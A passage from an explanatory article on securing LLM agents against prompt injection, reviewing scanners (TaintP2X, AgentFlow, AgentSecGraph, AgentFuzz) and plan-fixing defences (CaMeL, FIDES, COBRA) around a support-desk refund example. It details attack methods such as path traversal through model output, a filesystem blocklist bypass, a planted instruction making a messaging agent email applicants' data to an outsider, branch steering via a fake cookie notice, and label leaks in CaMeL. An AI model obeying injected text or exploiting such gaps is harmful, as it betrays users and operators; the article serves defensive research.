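Looking for helper functions added 16 real cases, the same benefit an analyst gets from repeating a text search for functions like `ask`. Filtering removed most of the false alarms but also some real cases. He and colleagues count four real cases that the full version lost, but their own figures fall from 95 to 78, which suggests it lost 17.

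The final count was 101 paths in 75 repositories. Of these, 74 led to running code or commands, 15 to files, 9 to fetching a web address, 2 to email and 1 to a database. The researchers sent 40 reports to the projects' developers, who confirmed seven flaws and had fixed five by publication. The other 33 reports may still be right, since open-source maintainers don't always answer. The team didn't report its other findings, for reasons such as an existing security advisory or a flaw that was only in demonstration code.

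One of their cases is AnyNode, a component for the image-generation program ComfyUI. It has a model write Python, checks the code against a list of forbidden names such as `eval` and `subprocess`, and runs it. The list left out `io.FileIO`, which also opens files, so the researchers could get the model to produce code that wrote a file on the host machine.

Another is gpt-engineer, a program that lets a model edit a codebase. It tries to keep edits inside one folder by checking that every path starts with `/tmp/repo/`. A model can return `/tmp/repo/../../root/hacked.txt`, which passes the check, but each `..` moves up one folder, so the file ends up outside. The researchers reported this path as the flaw. The same code also contains a model-decided branch, shown here in simplified form:

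```python
if resp.function_call.name == "edit_repo_file":
    apply_line_changes(path, changes)
else:
    log_error("No function call found")
```

Here the model's output decides whether the program edits anything. TaintP2X finds the bad file path because it is a value that reaches `open`. The TaintP2X paper doesn't treat the `if` as a finding, and correcting the path check would leave the `if` unchanged.

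### Searching for a prompt that works

A tool can run the program and look for a prompt that triggers something dangerous, instead of reading the code. AgentFuzz, which Fengyu Liu and others presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, does this by fuzzing, or running a program on many generated inputs. As He and colleagues describe it, a language model writes starting prompts that suit the program's features. The fuzzer runs them, ranks them using feedback from each run, and alters the best ones to get closer to a dangerous operation.

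A successful search produces a prompt that worked at least once, which is much stronger evidence than a path on a diagram. Finding no such prompt proves little, as with any test of a model. AgentFuzz also needs a working installation of each program, and its own evaluation covered only 20 agents.

He and colleagues tested AgentFuzz, TaintP2X and an older tool, LLMSmith, on 35 known flaws. They report 27 finds for TaintP2X, 17 for LLMSmith and 7 for AgentFuzz. Those totals count a flaw as missed even when a tool couldn't analyse the program or didn't cover that type of flaw. Leaving such cases out changes the picture:

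| Tool | Found | Flaws it could analyse | Share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaintP2X | 27 | 35 | 77% |
| LLMSmith | 17 | 22 | 77% |
| AgentFuzz | 7 | 12 | 58% |

TaintP2X's main advantage is coverage. Of the 22 flaws that LLMSmith could analyse, all of them code injection, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith found 17. AgentFuzz found two flaws that TaintP2X missed, in AutoGPT and the database assistant Vanna.

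Coverage matters, since a tool that can't start a program won't find anything in it. But 27 against 7 doesn't mean that fuzzing is four times worse on programs that do run under AgentFuzz. A team with such a program would do better to use both methods, with a static scan to list the candidates and fuzzing to find out which of them a prompt can trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest this combination for their own analyser.

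### What an agent may call

That analyser, AgentFlow (July 2026), handles the calls that agent frameworks create from settings. For the earlier example of a research agent and an operations agent that can send email, it draws these control-flow edges:

- research agent → web search
- research agent → operations agent
- operations agent → approval → email

AgentFlow represents each transition as a triple (a, g, t), where agent a may pass control to t, a tool or another agent, and g is the guard between them, or ⊥ if there is none. The model's output decides whether the program follows the first two edges, so AgentFlow's graph includes some model-decided branches, including ones with no `if` in the source code. The graph also records each agent's prompt, model and memory, and where data may travel.

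To find security risks, AgentFlow searches the graph for a prompt p, an agent a and a sensitive tool c that meet three conditions:

1. Data can flow from p to a.
2. Control can pass from a to c.
3. Data from a can enter c's arguments.

As published, the third condition excludes tools that take no arguments, such as a hypothetical `cancel_all_orders()`. An attacker would only need the model to call that tool. AgentFlow's graph could include an edge to it, but the search wouldn't report it.

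The definition also includes paths with a guard, so the email that needs a person's approval would count just like one that doesn't. The paths start from prompts, but the definition doesn't specify who can write to them, so the analyst has to work that out.

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python projects and found such risks in 238 of them, or 4.4%. In their abstract they give 238 as the number of risks, but their results make clear that it is the number of projects, which had 4,357 separate findings between them. The most common danger was sending data outside the program (129 projects), followed by file access (74), database queries (42) and running commands or code (41), with some projects having more than one.

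Two of the researchers then checked 100 findings by hand and accepted 73. They also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no finding, and found nine missed risks. These samples aren't enough to work out what share of all risks AgentFlow finds, because that also depends on how many agents have powerful tools but no finding. If there were 5,000 such agents, a 9% miss rate would mean about 450 with an unreported risk.

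AgentFlow recovers more structure than earlier tools. On 60 sampled projects, it found 639 control-flow edges, compared with 352 for Agentic Radar and 185 for Agent-Wiz. Agentic Radar failed on 29 of the projects, which partly explains its lower count. AgentFlow also over-approximates, so its higher count doesn't prove that it is more accurate.

### From a flagged operation to a vulnerability

Cui's AgentSecGraph (October 2026) searches more broadly. It lists every operation that might matter for security, such as running a command, writing a file, controlling a browser or calling an outside service, then works backward to collect evidence about each one. For instance, if a framework offers a function to the model as a tool, AgentSecGraph treats the function's parameters as possible sources, because the model fills them in.

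It found 23,866 such operations in 67 repositories of agent software, in 51 minutes on a laptop. For 41.15% of the operations, it found evidence that a value from one of these sources may reach the operation, and for 12.88% it found a possible guard.

Neither percentage is a rate of vulnerabilities, because a tool can rightly flag code that isn't vulnerable. For example, a coding assistant might contain the line `open(path, "w")`, where the model supplies `path`. The tool would be right to flag it, but a coding assistant is supposed to write files. If it runs on a programmer's own laptop and reads only that programmer's requests, the programmer gains nothing by attacking it. For the line to be a vulnerability, an outsider has to be able to influence the path, any checks have to fail, and the assistant has to have access to files that the outsider couldn't already change.

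Much of that information isn't in the code. AgentSecGraph found no explicit evidence about the program's privileges for any of the 23,866 operations, because privileges usually depend on how someone installs the program and which account runs it.

An operation without evidence may still be unsafe, because AgentSecGraph follows values only locally and analyzes JavaScript and TypeScript less well than Python. It found a possible source for 84% of the operations that write files, but for only 11% of calls to external tools and under 2% of browser actions. Cui warns against reading these differences as differences in risk. Similarly, the 87% outside the 12.88% may still have guards in another function or in a server's settings.

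Cui's reference set contains 22 reproduced behaviours, one of which is a confirmed vulnerability. Cui chose them for targeted testing rather than at random, so the rate of 1 in 22 can't be used to estimate how many of the 23,866 operations are vulnerable.

The definition of a guard can also change while the program stays the same. In CodeQL 2.26.4, GitHub tightened its rules for automated jobs that check who triggered them. Such a check now counts as protection only if the event that starts the job supplies the name being checked, so some jobs that used to pass may now be flagged.

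### Why the scores can't be ranked

It is tempting to line up these tools by percentage, but the percentages measure different things:

| Tool | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL's prompt query | "High" precision | GitHub's own label, given without a figure |
| TaintP2X | 77.1% | Known flaws that it found |
| TaintP2X | 68% | Candidates left after filtering that were real |
| AgentFuzz | 7 of 35 | Known flaws that it found, counting 23 it couldn't analyse as misses |
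| AgentFlow | 73% | Sampled findings that reviewers accepted |
| AgentSecGraph | 41.15% | Operations with evidence of a source |
| AgentSecGraph | 91.1% | Relevant context that it kept in nine test cases |

The two studies also scanned different programs. He and colleagues scanned fairly popular repositories that contain both a model client and a dangerous function, while Wang and colleagues scanned projects that use one of five agent frameworks. Even if the two scanners were equally good, scanning the first collection should turn up more paths into `exec`, and scanning the second should turn up more tools that a framework connects.

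Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a correct finding. Of the 27 AgentFlow findings that its reviewers rejected, 25 had a valid path from the prompt to the tool, but the reviewers thought the tool did too little harm, for example because it only read a file or ran a restricted calculator. Accepting those 25 would raise AgentFlow's precision from 73% to 98%. By contrast, He and colleagues include reading arbitrary files among the flaws that TaintP2X should find, so the same finding could count as correct in one evaluation and as a false positive in the other.

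In Cui's comparison, AgentSecGraph's full output kept 91.1% of the relevant context, while a stripped-down version showing only the dangerous operation kept 20.0%. The stripped-down version could hardly have scored well, because it leaves out sources and guards by design. The comparison shows that the full graph retains the information a reviewer needs, including all five guards in the test cases, but it doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the tool would find.

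A fair ranking would need all the tools to run on the same programs, with an agreed list of flaws. The test on 35 known flaws comes closest, but two of its three tools couldn't analyse many of the cases.

### Would any of them catch the refund?

The ticket influences the refund through an implicit flow, and none of the published descriptions shows a code scanner reporting one like it.

TaintP2X traces each variable from where a program sets it to where the program uses it, and only reports paths that end with a value entering a dangerous function. AgentSecGraph works backward from the values that an operation uses. TaintP2X's path would end at `order.id` and `order.total`, and AgentSecGraph would start from them, but neither value contains anything from the model. CodeQL's new query covers only what happens before the model replies.

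AgentFlow comes closer because its graph includes the model's choices between tools and agents. But it relies on recognising agent frameworks, and the support desk doesn't use one. If the shop rebuilt the program on a framework and made `refund` a tool, the graph could show that the model may call `refund`. Whether AgentFlow then reported a risk would depend on the tool's arguments and on whether it classified `refund` as sensitive.

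That last condition is a problem for all of these tools. Their lists of dangerous operations contain general-purpose functions such as `exec`, `open` and `requests.get`. A company's own `refund` function won't be on them unless somebody adds it. A scanner might detect a network request inside `refund`, but it can't distinguish that request, which moves money, from the one inside `search_help`, which only fetches a help page.

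The word "implicit" in these papers can mislead readers. Wang and colleagues use it for information that travels between agents through shared memory, and He and colleagues use it for values that TaintP2X fails to track when a program loads or generates code while running. In both cases a value still travels from one place to another, unlike in the implicit flows that Denning and Denning described.

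IAL-Scan and NeuroTaint, both covered in earlier sections, take the model's decisions into account, but IAL-Scan reports only loops without an effective limit, and NeuroTaint works only on finished runs.

Nobody has published a test of whether the scanners would miss the refund, so we don't know that they would. The 35 known flaws all involve attackers' content ending up in code, a database query, a file path or a web address, so a tool's score on them doesn't show how well it detects yes-or-no decisions. Researchers could test this directly with little effort by running each tool on a few dozen small programs in which a model's answer triggers a payment, a deletion or a grant of access with fixed arguments, and counting how many it reports.

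AgentFuzz might do best on such a test. A tool that runs the program could detect that `refund` ran, whether the ticket reached an argument or only affected which branch was taken. The description of AgentFuzz by He and colleagues doesn't make clear whether it works this way, and someone would still have to add `refund` to its list of targets.

A static tool for these cases seems feasible too. It could find model replies the way TaintP2X does, then report every dangerous operation that runs only if a reply meets some condition. Most agents are built to trigger operations, so the tool would probably raise many alarms, and developers would have to keep the list of dangerous operations short. Until someone builds and tests such a tool, a clean scan doesn't show that the payment is safe without a guard.

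## Does fixing the program's paths in advance remove the threat?

A developer can design the program so that model-decided branches do less harm, instead of looking for them in finished code. The best-known way is to have a model write out everything the program may do before any model reads untrusted text, so that an attacker's message can't add a step. This stops a large class of attacks, but it wouldn't stop the support desk's bad refund, because paying the customer is already one of the steps.

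### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

The idea goes back to *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) by the programmer Simon Willison, who wanted an assistant that could read email without obeying an email that told it to delete all the others. His pattern has a privileged model, which decides which tools to call based on the user's request and never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text and has no tools.

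When the quarantined model summarises a document, the program stores the result under a name such as `summary`. The privileged model can then have the program email `summary` to a colleague without receiving its contents. An instruction hidden in the document may corrupt the summary, but the quarantined model can't call any tools.

Hidden text can still change a value, though. If the user says "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting", the quarantined model has to identify the document from the meeting notes, so anyone who can edit the notes can change which document it picks.

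CaMeL, a 2025 system from DeepMind, adds checks on such values, and Willison welcomed it partly because it addresses a flaw in the earlier pattern. The privileged model first writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the quarantined model when the plan needs something read, and records where each value came from and who may see it. Before a tool call, the interpreter can check those records against a policy, such as a ban on emailing private data to people who don't have access to it.

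*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft in which the planner chooses one step at a time. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or secret. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner may read the contents, but FIDES then labels everything the planner does afterwards as untrusted, and a policy can block any untrusted call to an important tool. With such policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, the collection of injection attacks that Xu and colleagues also used.

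These labels cover both the choice of tool and its arguments, which is more than the code scanners cover. If the planner read a ticket and then called `refund`, FIDES would label the call itself untrusted, even though the order number and amount came from the shop's database.

A strict policy would then block the refund, along with every other refund that depends on a ticket, including legitimate ones. Costa and colleagues propose an exception. The planner can ask the quarantined model for a yes or no, and a policy may accept that answer in an important call because it limits the influence of untrusted text to one bit. This is sensible when the danger is a smuggled address or a leaked password, but a dishonest customer can still get a refund by manipulating that one answer.

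### What the guarantee covers

Security researchers call the main guarantee control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it for agents in terms of a control-flow plan, which is a program written in advance that determines which tools run, and in what order, given the results of earlier steps. An agent has control-flow integrity if it never leaves such a plan and the plan depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

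Untrusted text can therefore select a branch that the plan contains, but can't add one. Suppose the plan for a customer's question contains only a help search and a reply. The help-page comment that tricked the support desk into calling `change_address` could still make the reply wrong, but no wording could make it change the address. This holds for weak and strong models alike, so it is a much better assurance than any number of failed attacks.

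The definition also assumes that the user can be trusted, but at a support desk the user is a customer the shop has reason to doubt. If the shop passed the ticket to the privileged model, the customer would in effect write the plan. The shop therefore has to treat the ticket as data and write a plan that covers every kind of ticket, with conditions to choose between them. Those conditions then depend on a model that reads the ticket.

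Some tasks don't fit a plan written in advance. For example, if a user asks for today's items on a to-do list to be completed, the planner can't know the steps until something reads the list. If outsiders can add items to the list, they can set the steps.

Other tasks are poorly suited to paths fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents had to solve together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Many failures occurred because the need for a step became clear only after a tool had returned its result.

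### Agents that pass text to other agents

The guarantee can also disappear when several protected agents work together. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack, a workplace chat service. The coordinator got the applications from a database agent, had a quarantined model summarise them, and passed the result to a messaging agent with a line like this:

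```python
notification_agent(f"Send this summary to Julie via Slack: {summary}")
```

The attacker had planted an instruction in the database, and the summary included it. The first two agents treated it as data and kept to their plans. But the messaging agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's request. When an ordinary placeholder in the prompt was filled with text containing the planted instruction, the agent's privileged model followed it and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

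Their remedy gives each call between agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data that is hidden from the receiving planner. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In 949 attacked runs per model, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL, 0.5% with each agent protected separately, and never with the two channels. Without CaMeL, no attacks succeeded on GPT-5.5 and only 1.5% succeeded on Claude Fable 5, so this benchmark can show little benefit from the protection for the best models.

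### A variable that keeps the wrong label

CaMeL's interpreter can account for conditions that depend on untrusted or secret data, but it misses some cases. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example that it catches, in which a program sends an email only if a secret bank balance is above a threshold. The email's text is fixed, but sending it would reveal that the balance is above the threshold. CaMeL blocks the email because the call is inside an `if` that tests a secret.

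The tracking fails if the condition changes a variable and the program tests that variable later. This refund code uses the same trick, with an untrusted answer in place of the secret balance:

```python
hold = True
pay = True
if answer == "yes":
    hold = False
if hold:
    pay = False
if pay:
    refund(order.id, order.total)
```

CaMeL updates a variable's label only when it runs an assignment to that variable. The labels therefore come out like this:

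| Answer | `hold` | `pay` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | Becomes False, labelled untrusted | Stays True, labelled trusted | The shop pays |
| "no" | Stays True, labelled trusted | Becomes False, labelled trusted | The shop doesn't pay |

If the answer is "yes", the program skips the line that changes `pay`, so nothing updates its label. If the answer is "no", it skips the line that changes `hold`, so the next `if` appears to test trusted data. Either way, `pay` ends up matching the answer while its label remains trusted, and a policy that blocks untrusted refunds lets this one through. Denning and Denning described this kind of implicit flow. An attacker can't write this code into the plan, but a planner could write it innocently, since programmers often set flags like these.

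Garby and colleagues found another leak in the loop that restarts CaMeL after a failure. Whether a policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so each run may reveal one bit of it. The restart loop is outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so an attacker can repeat this to recover the whole secret.

They built a small programming language that closes such gaps by labelling every value at every step, with computer-checked security proofs. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in the language resisted attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, and turning them on halved CaMeL's completion rate.

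Their guarantee is stricter than control-flow integrity because it stops untrusted text from affecting trusted actions, even by influencing which branch runs. A shop that wants tickets to affect refunds would have to write an explicit exception. The exception doesn't make the refund safer, but a reviewer can find it and question it.

A written plan also allows some of the analysis that an open-ended agent loop rules out. *CaMeLoT* (2026) turns a CaMeL plan into a control-flow graph and checks all its paths against a set of rules before anything runs. If it can't determine whether a value will be trustworthy, it treats it as untrustworthy. A plan that breaks a rule goes back to the planner for repair.

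### Steering a program between its own branches

Computer-use agents work from screenshots and operate a machine with clicks and keystrokes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents in a system called CaMeL-NOVA. Its planner has no access to the screen, so it has to plan in advance for every state the screen might be in. While the plan runs, a quarantined model answers questions about the screen, such as whether a browser is open, and its answers select the branches.

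This design leaves room for an attack that the researchers named branch steering. The attacker manipulates what the quarantined model observes so that the program takes a harmful branch that the plan already contains. Their main example uses a fake cookie notice:

1. Many websites ask visitors to accept cookies, so the plan contains a branch that looks for such a notice and clicks to accept it.
2. The attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice.
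3. The quarantined model reports that a notice is on the screen and gives its position.
4. The program clicks there, as planned, and the browser opens the attacker's site.

Nobody has injected an instruction, and every step was in the plan. The advertisement makes the condition "is there a cookie notice?" evaluate to true and also supplies the place to click, so a defence that protected only the condition would not protect the click.

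Foerster and colleagues tried to detect the fake notices in two ways. One compared the model's answer with the page's underlying structure. It caught 6 of 10 attacks and raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks. The other added a second model that looked at the screenshot. It caught 5 of 10 attacks of a harder kind and raised false alarms on 3 of 17 harmless tasks. Some attacks failed simply because the plan looked only for a real button, and the advertisement was a single image with no real button in it.

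### Longer plans give an attacker more to choose from

Planning for the unexpected takes a lot of branches. Foerster and colleagues counted them in plans for AgentDojo, where tools return tidy data, and in plans for OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real desktop:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | OSWorld, basic prompt | OSWorld, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
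| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's output | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

(The 1.9 is doubtful, since a breakdown of the same branches by type suggests that about a fifth of them depend on a model or tool, not half.)

Twenty-four yes-or-no branches in sequence would allow 2²⁴ routes, or nearly 17 million. Real plans have fewer because many branches are nested. But a guarantee that the program will never leave its plan gives less protection when the plan is this large. The extra branches also make the agent useful. On one set of 60 tasks, the basic prompt solved 11 within three attempts and CaMeL-NOVA solved 35.

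The researchers report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but that figure uses the most favourable way to count. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks without protection. With CaMeL-NOVA, it solved 62 of these (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. Five attempts help a user only if there is a way to tell which one worked.

A version based on FIDES did about as well but cost $76 for 17 tasks, compared with $5.40, because it runs the planner at every step. FIDES normally hides results from the planner, which would have prevented the planner from branching on them. The researchers therefore let the planner see yes-or-no answers about the results, but limited how often it could reuse any one result, because unlimited answers would eventually reveal everything in it.

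None of these tests included the policies that CaMeL and FIDES can use to restrict data. Foerster and colleagues left them out on purpose, because a policy can restrict `send_email(to, subject, body)` by its arguments, but `click(x, y)` might close a window or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen. They also doubt that ordinary users could write good policies. So their attacks show how a fixed plan performs alone, not that CaMeL fails with suitable policies and well-defined tools.

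How much an attacker can gain depends on what the plan contains. An attacker can get the program to open a hostile website by manipulating one of the model's answers. To steal a user's money, the attacker needs a plan that already includes a transfer, a logged-in account, and at least two manipulated answers that agree, such as one about the recipient and one about which button to press. These requirements protect most users most of the time. The support desk is an easier target because its plan always includes a payment, the attacker is already the recipient, and one wrong answer releases the money.

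### Putting limits on each branch

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces STEER-Bench, a benchmark for this problem with 101 tasks in nine areas, including bank transfers, warehouse orders and drug doses. Only some of the attacks could run on other agents, which left 74 configurations for comparison. The attacks succeeded in 67 of these (90.5%) against an ordinary agent and in 65 (87.8%) against CaMeL-NOVA.

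The benchmark contains only situations where steering should work, so these figures don't estimate how often it happens in practice. A difference of two attacks, with one run of each, is also too small to show that the fixed plan helped. CaMeL-NOVA also failed to stop 89% of the attacks that tried to add an action outside the plan, even though its guarantee should prevent this. This is probably because the scoring was based on what happened on the website, where a planned click can have an unplanned effect.

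Zingrillo and colleagues' own system, COBRA, keeps the fixed plan and adds limits on what the program may send from each branch, and where. It works in six steps:

1. A trusted planner writes a branching plan from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved.
2. Ordinary code reads the plan and lists every branch and the variable that each condition tests, such as a displayed price that must be at most $50.
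3. The planner attaches limits to each branch. They cover the sites the program may contact, the operations it may use there, and the values it may send. It does this before anything reads the screen.
4. While the plan runs, a quarantined model reads values from the screen in a fixed format, such as a number for a price. Ordinary code then evaluates the condition and picks the branch.
5. COBRA applies that branch's limits together with those of any branch around it, and drops them when the program leaves the branch.
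6. A checkpoint between the agent and the network compares each outgoing web request or tool call with the current limits. If the branch allows a payment of $40, it blocks a request for $80.

The position of a click doesn't show what the click does, so in the last step COBRA ignores the position and checks the request that the click produced, which contains an address and named fields.

COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the full benchmark. When the researchers switched off whichever protection an attack targeted, 174 of the 199 succeeded, so these protections evidently stopped most of the attacks. On harmless runs, COBRA kept 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's success rate and wrongly blocked something in 4 of 138. The 97% excludes requests that lacked an essential value, which COBRA mostly stopped to ask the user for.

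Fixing the paths in advance seems to reduce task completion more on general tasks. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles and up to five attempts per task, COBRA completed 140 of 361 desktop tasks, while the same model working as an ordinary agent completed 184.

### What the limits don't check

Zingrillo and colleagues state that checking a request doesn't establish that the branch's condition was true. If a customer falsely reports a broken parcel, the program enters the refund branch and sends a refund that the branch allows. COBRA also checks each request separately and doesn't count them, so a branch that permits a $40 payment may permit it ten times.

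The limits also have to be right, and a model writes them. The researchers worked out the correct limits for 30 cases by hand and compared them with COBRA's, which passed in 28. Of the other two, one blocked something the user had authorised and one allowed something the user hadn't. Only the second kind of error would help an attacker, but one case in 30 is too few to estimate how common it is.

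COBRA can restrict what an agent does on a site only if it has an approved list of operations for that site. Otherwise, it can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. In a test on another benchmark, a user asked the agent to comment on a GitLab project, and the attack tried to add a key that gives access to the code. Both requests go to the same site. All 14 same-site attacks succeeded without the lists, and none succeeded with them. Few websites publish such lists. The researchers' tool for generating them covered every necessary operation in 18 of 25 tasks.

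The checkpoint can't enforce every restriction. A shop's checkout request may contain item numbers but no price, so COBRA can't enforce a spending limit on it. The checkpoint also can't distinguish a polite comment from an abusive one, and email that a desktop program sends directly bypasses it.

### The refund under a fixed plan

Most of this machinery would change little at branch 2 of the support desk, which already follows a fixed plan. The developer wrote both outcomes in advance and the model only chooses between them, so a dishonest customer can get the wrong outcome without introducing a new action. The design would help much more at branch 5, where the model can currently pick any tool with any arguments.

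COBRA's planner checks with the user before committing to a plan if the user's permission depends on a fact that only untrusted text can establish. Branch 2 depends on such a fact, whether a vase arrived broken, so COBRA would check with the shop. This is safe, but the shop then has to do the work it wanted the model to do.

The alternative is to accept that the model will sometimes be wrong and limit what a wrong answer can cost. An earlier section suggested a cap of 50 on each automatic refund and one refund per order. Those limits still leave the total open, since 300 dishonest customers could take 15,000 between them. A daily budget closes that gap:

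```python
if answer == "yes" and order.total <= 50 \
        and db.reserve_refund(order.id, order.total, daily_budget=1000):
    refund(order.id, order.total)
else:
    pass_to_staff(ticket)
```

Here `reserve_refund` returns true only if the order has had no refund and the day's total would stay within 1,000. It has to check and record the refund in a single database step, because otherwise two tickets that arrive together could both pass the check before either refund is recorded. The shop then loses at most 1,000 a day through this branch, even if every customer lies and the model's output selects it every time.

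The budget creates another problem, though a smaller one for most shops. Someone can use it up early in the morning with false claims, and honest customers then have to wait for a member of staff.

### Moving decisions back into written conditions

Often the safest change is to use ordinary code instead of the model for any decision that code can make. Salesforce has built a product around this idea. The company says that in its earlier system for building agents, the model made every decision while the program ran, from interpreting the request to selecting the action. It now says that a loan approval can't depend on an agent that may reason differently each time.

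Its newer language, Agent Script, mixes code and prompts in one file (Salesforce, 2026). Salesforce's *Agent Script Language Characteristics* describes lines that follow an arrow as logic, which runs the same way every time and can set variables, run actions and choose branches. Lines that follow a vertical bar are text for the model.

Salesforce's *Agent Script Flow of Control* gives an example in which code looks up a parcel's delivery date, runs a check for lateness, and tests the result with an `if`. If the parcel is late, the code adds to the prompt an instruction to apologise. The model receives the prompt only after these steps. A customer can't trigger the instruction by persuading the model that a punctual parcel was late, because the code decides that and the model only words the reply.

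A shop could write most of its refund rules this way, including the age of the order, the cap and the one-refund limit. But the model still affects which code runs, because it usually picks the topic at the start of each request. A customer's wording can therefore influence which set of rules applies, so any limit on payments has to be inside every topic that can issue them.
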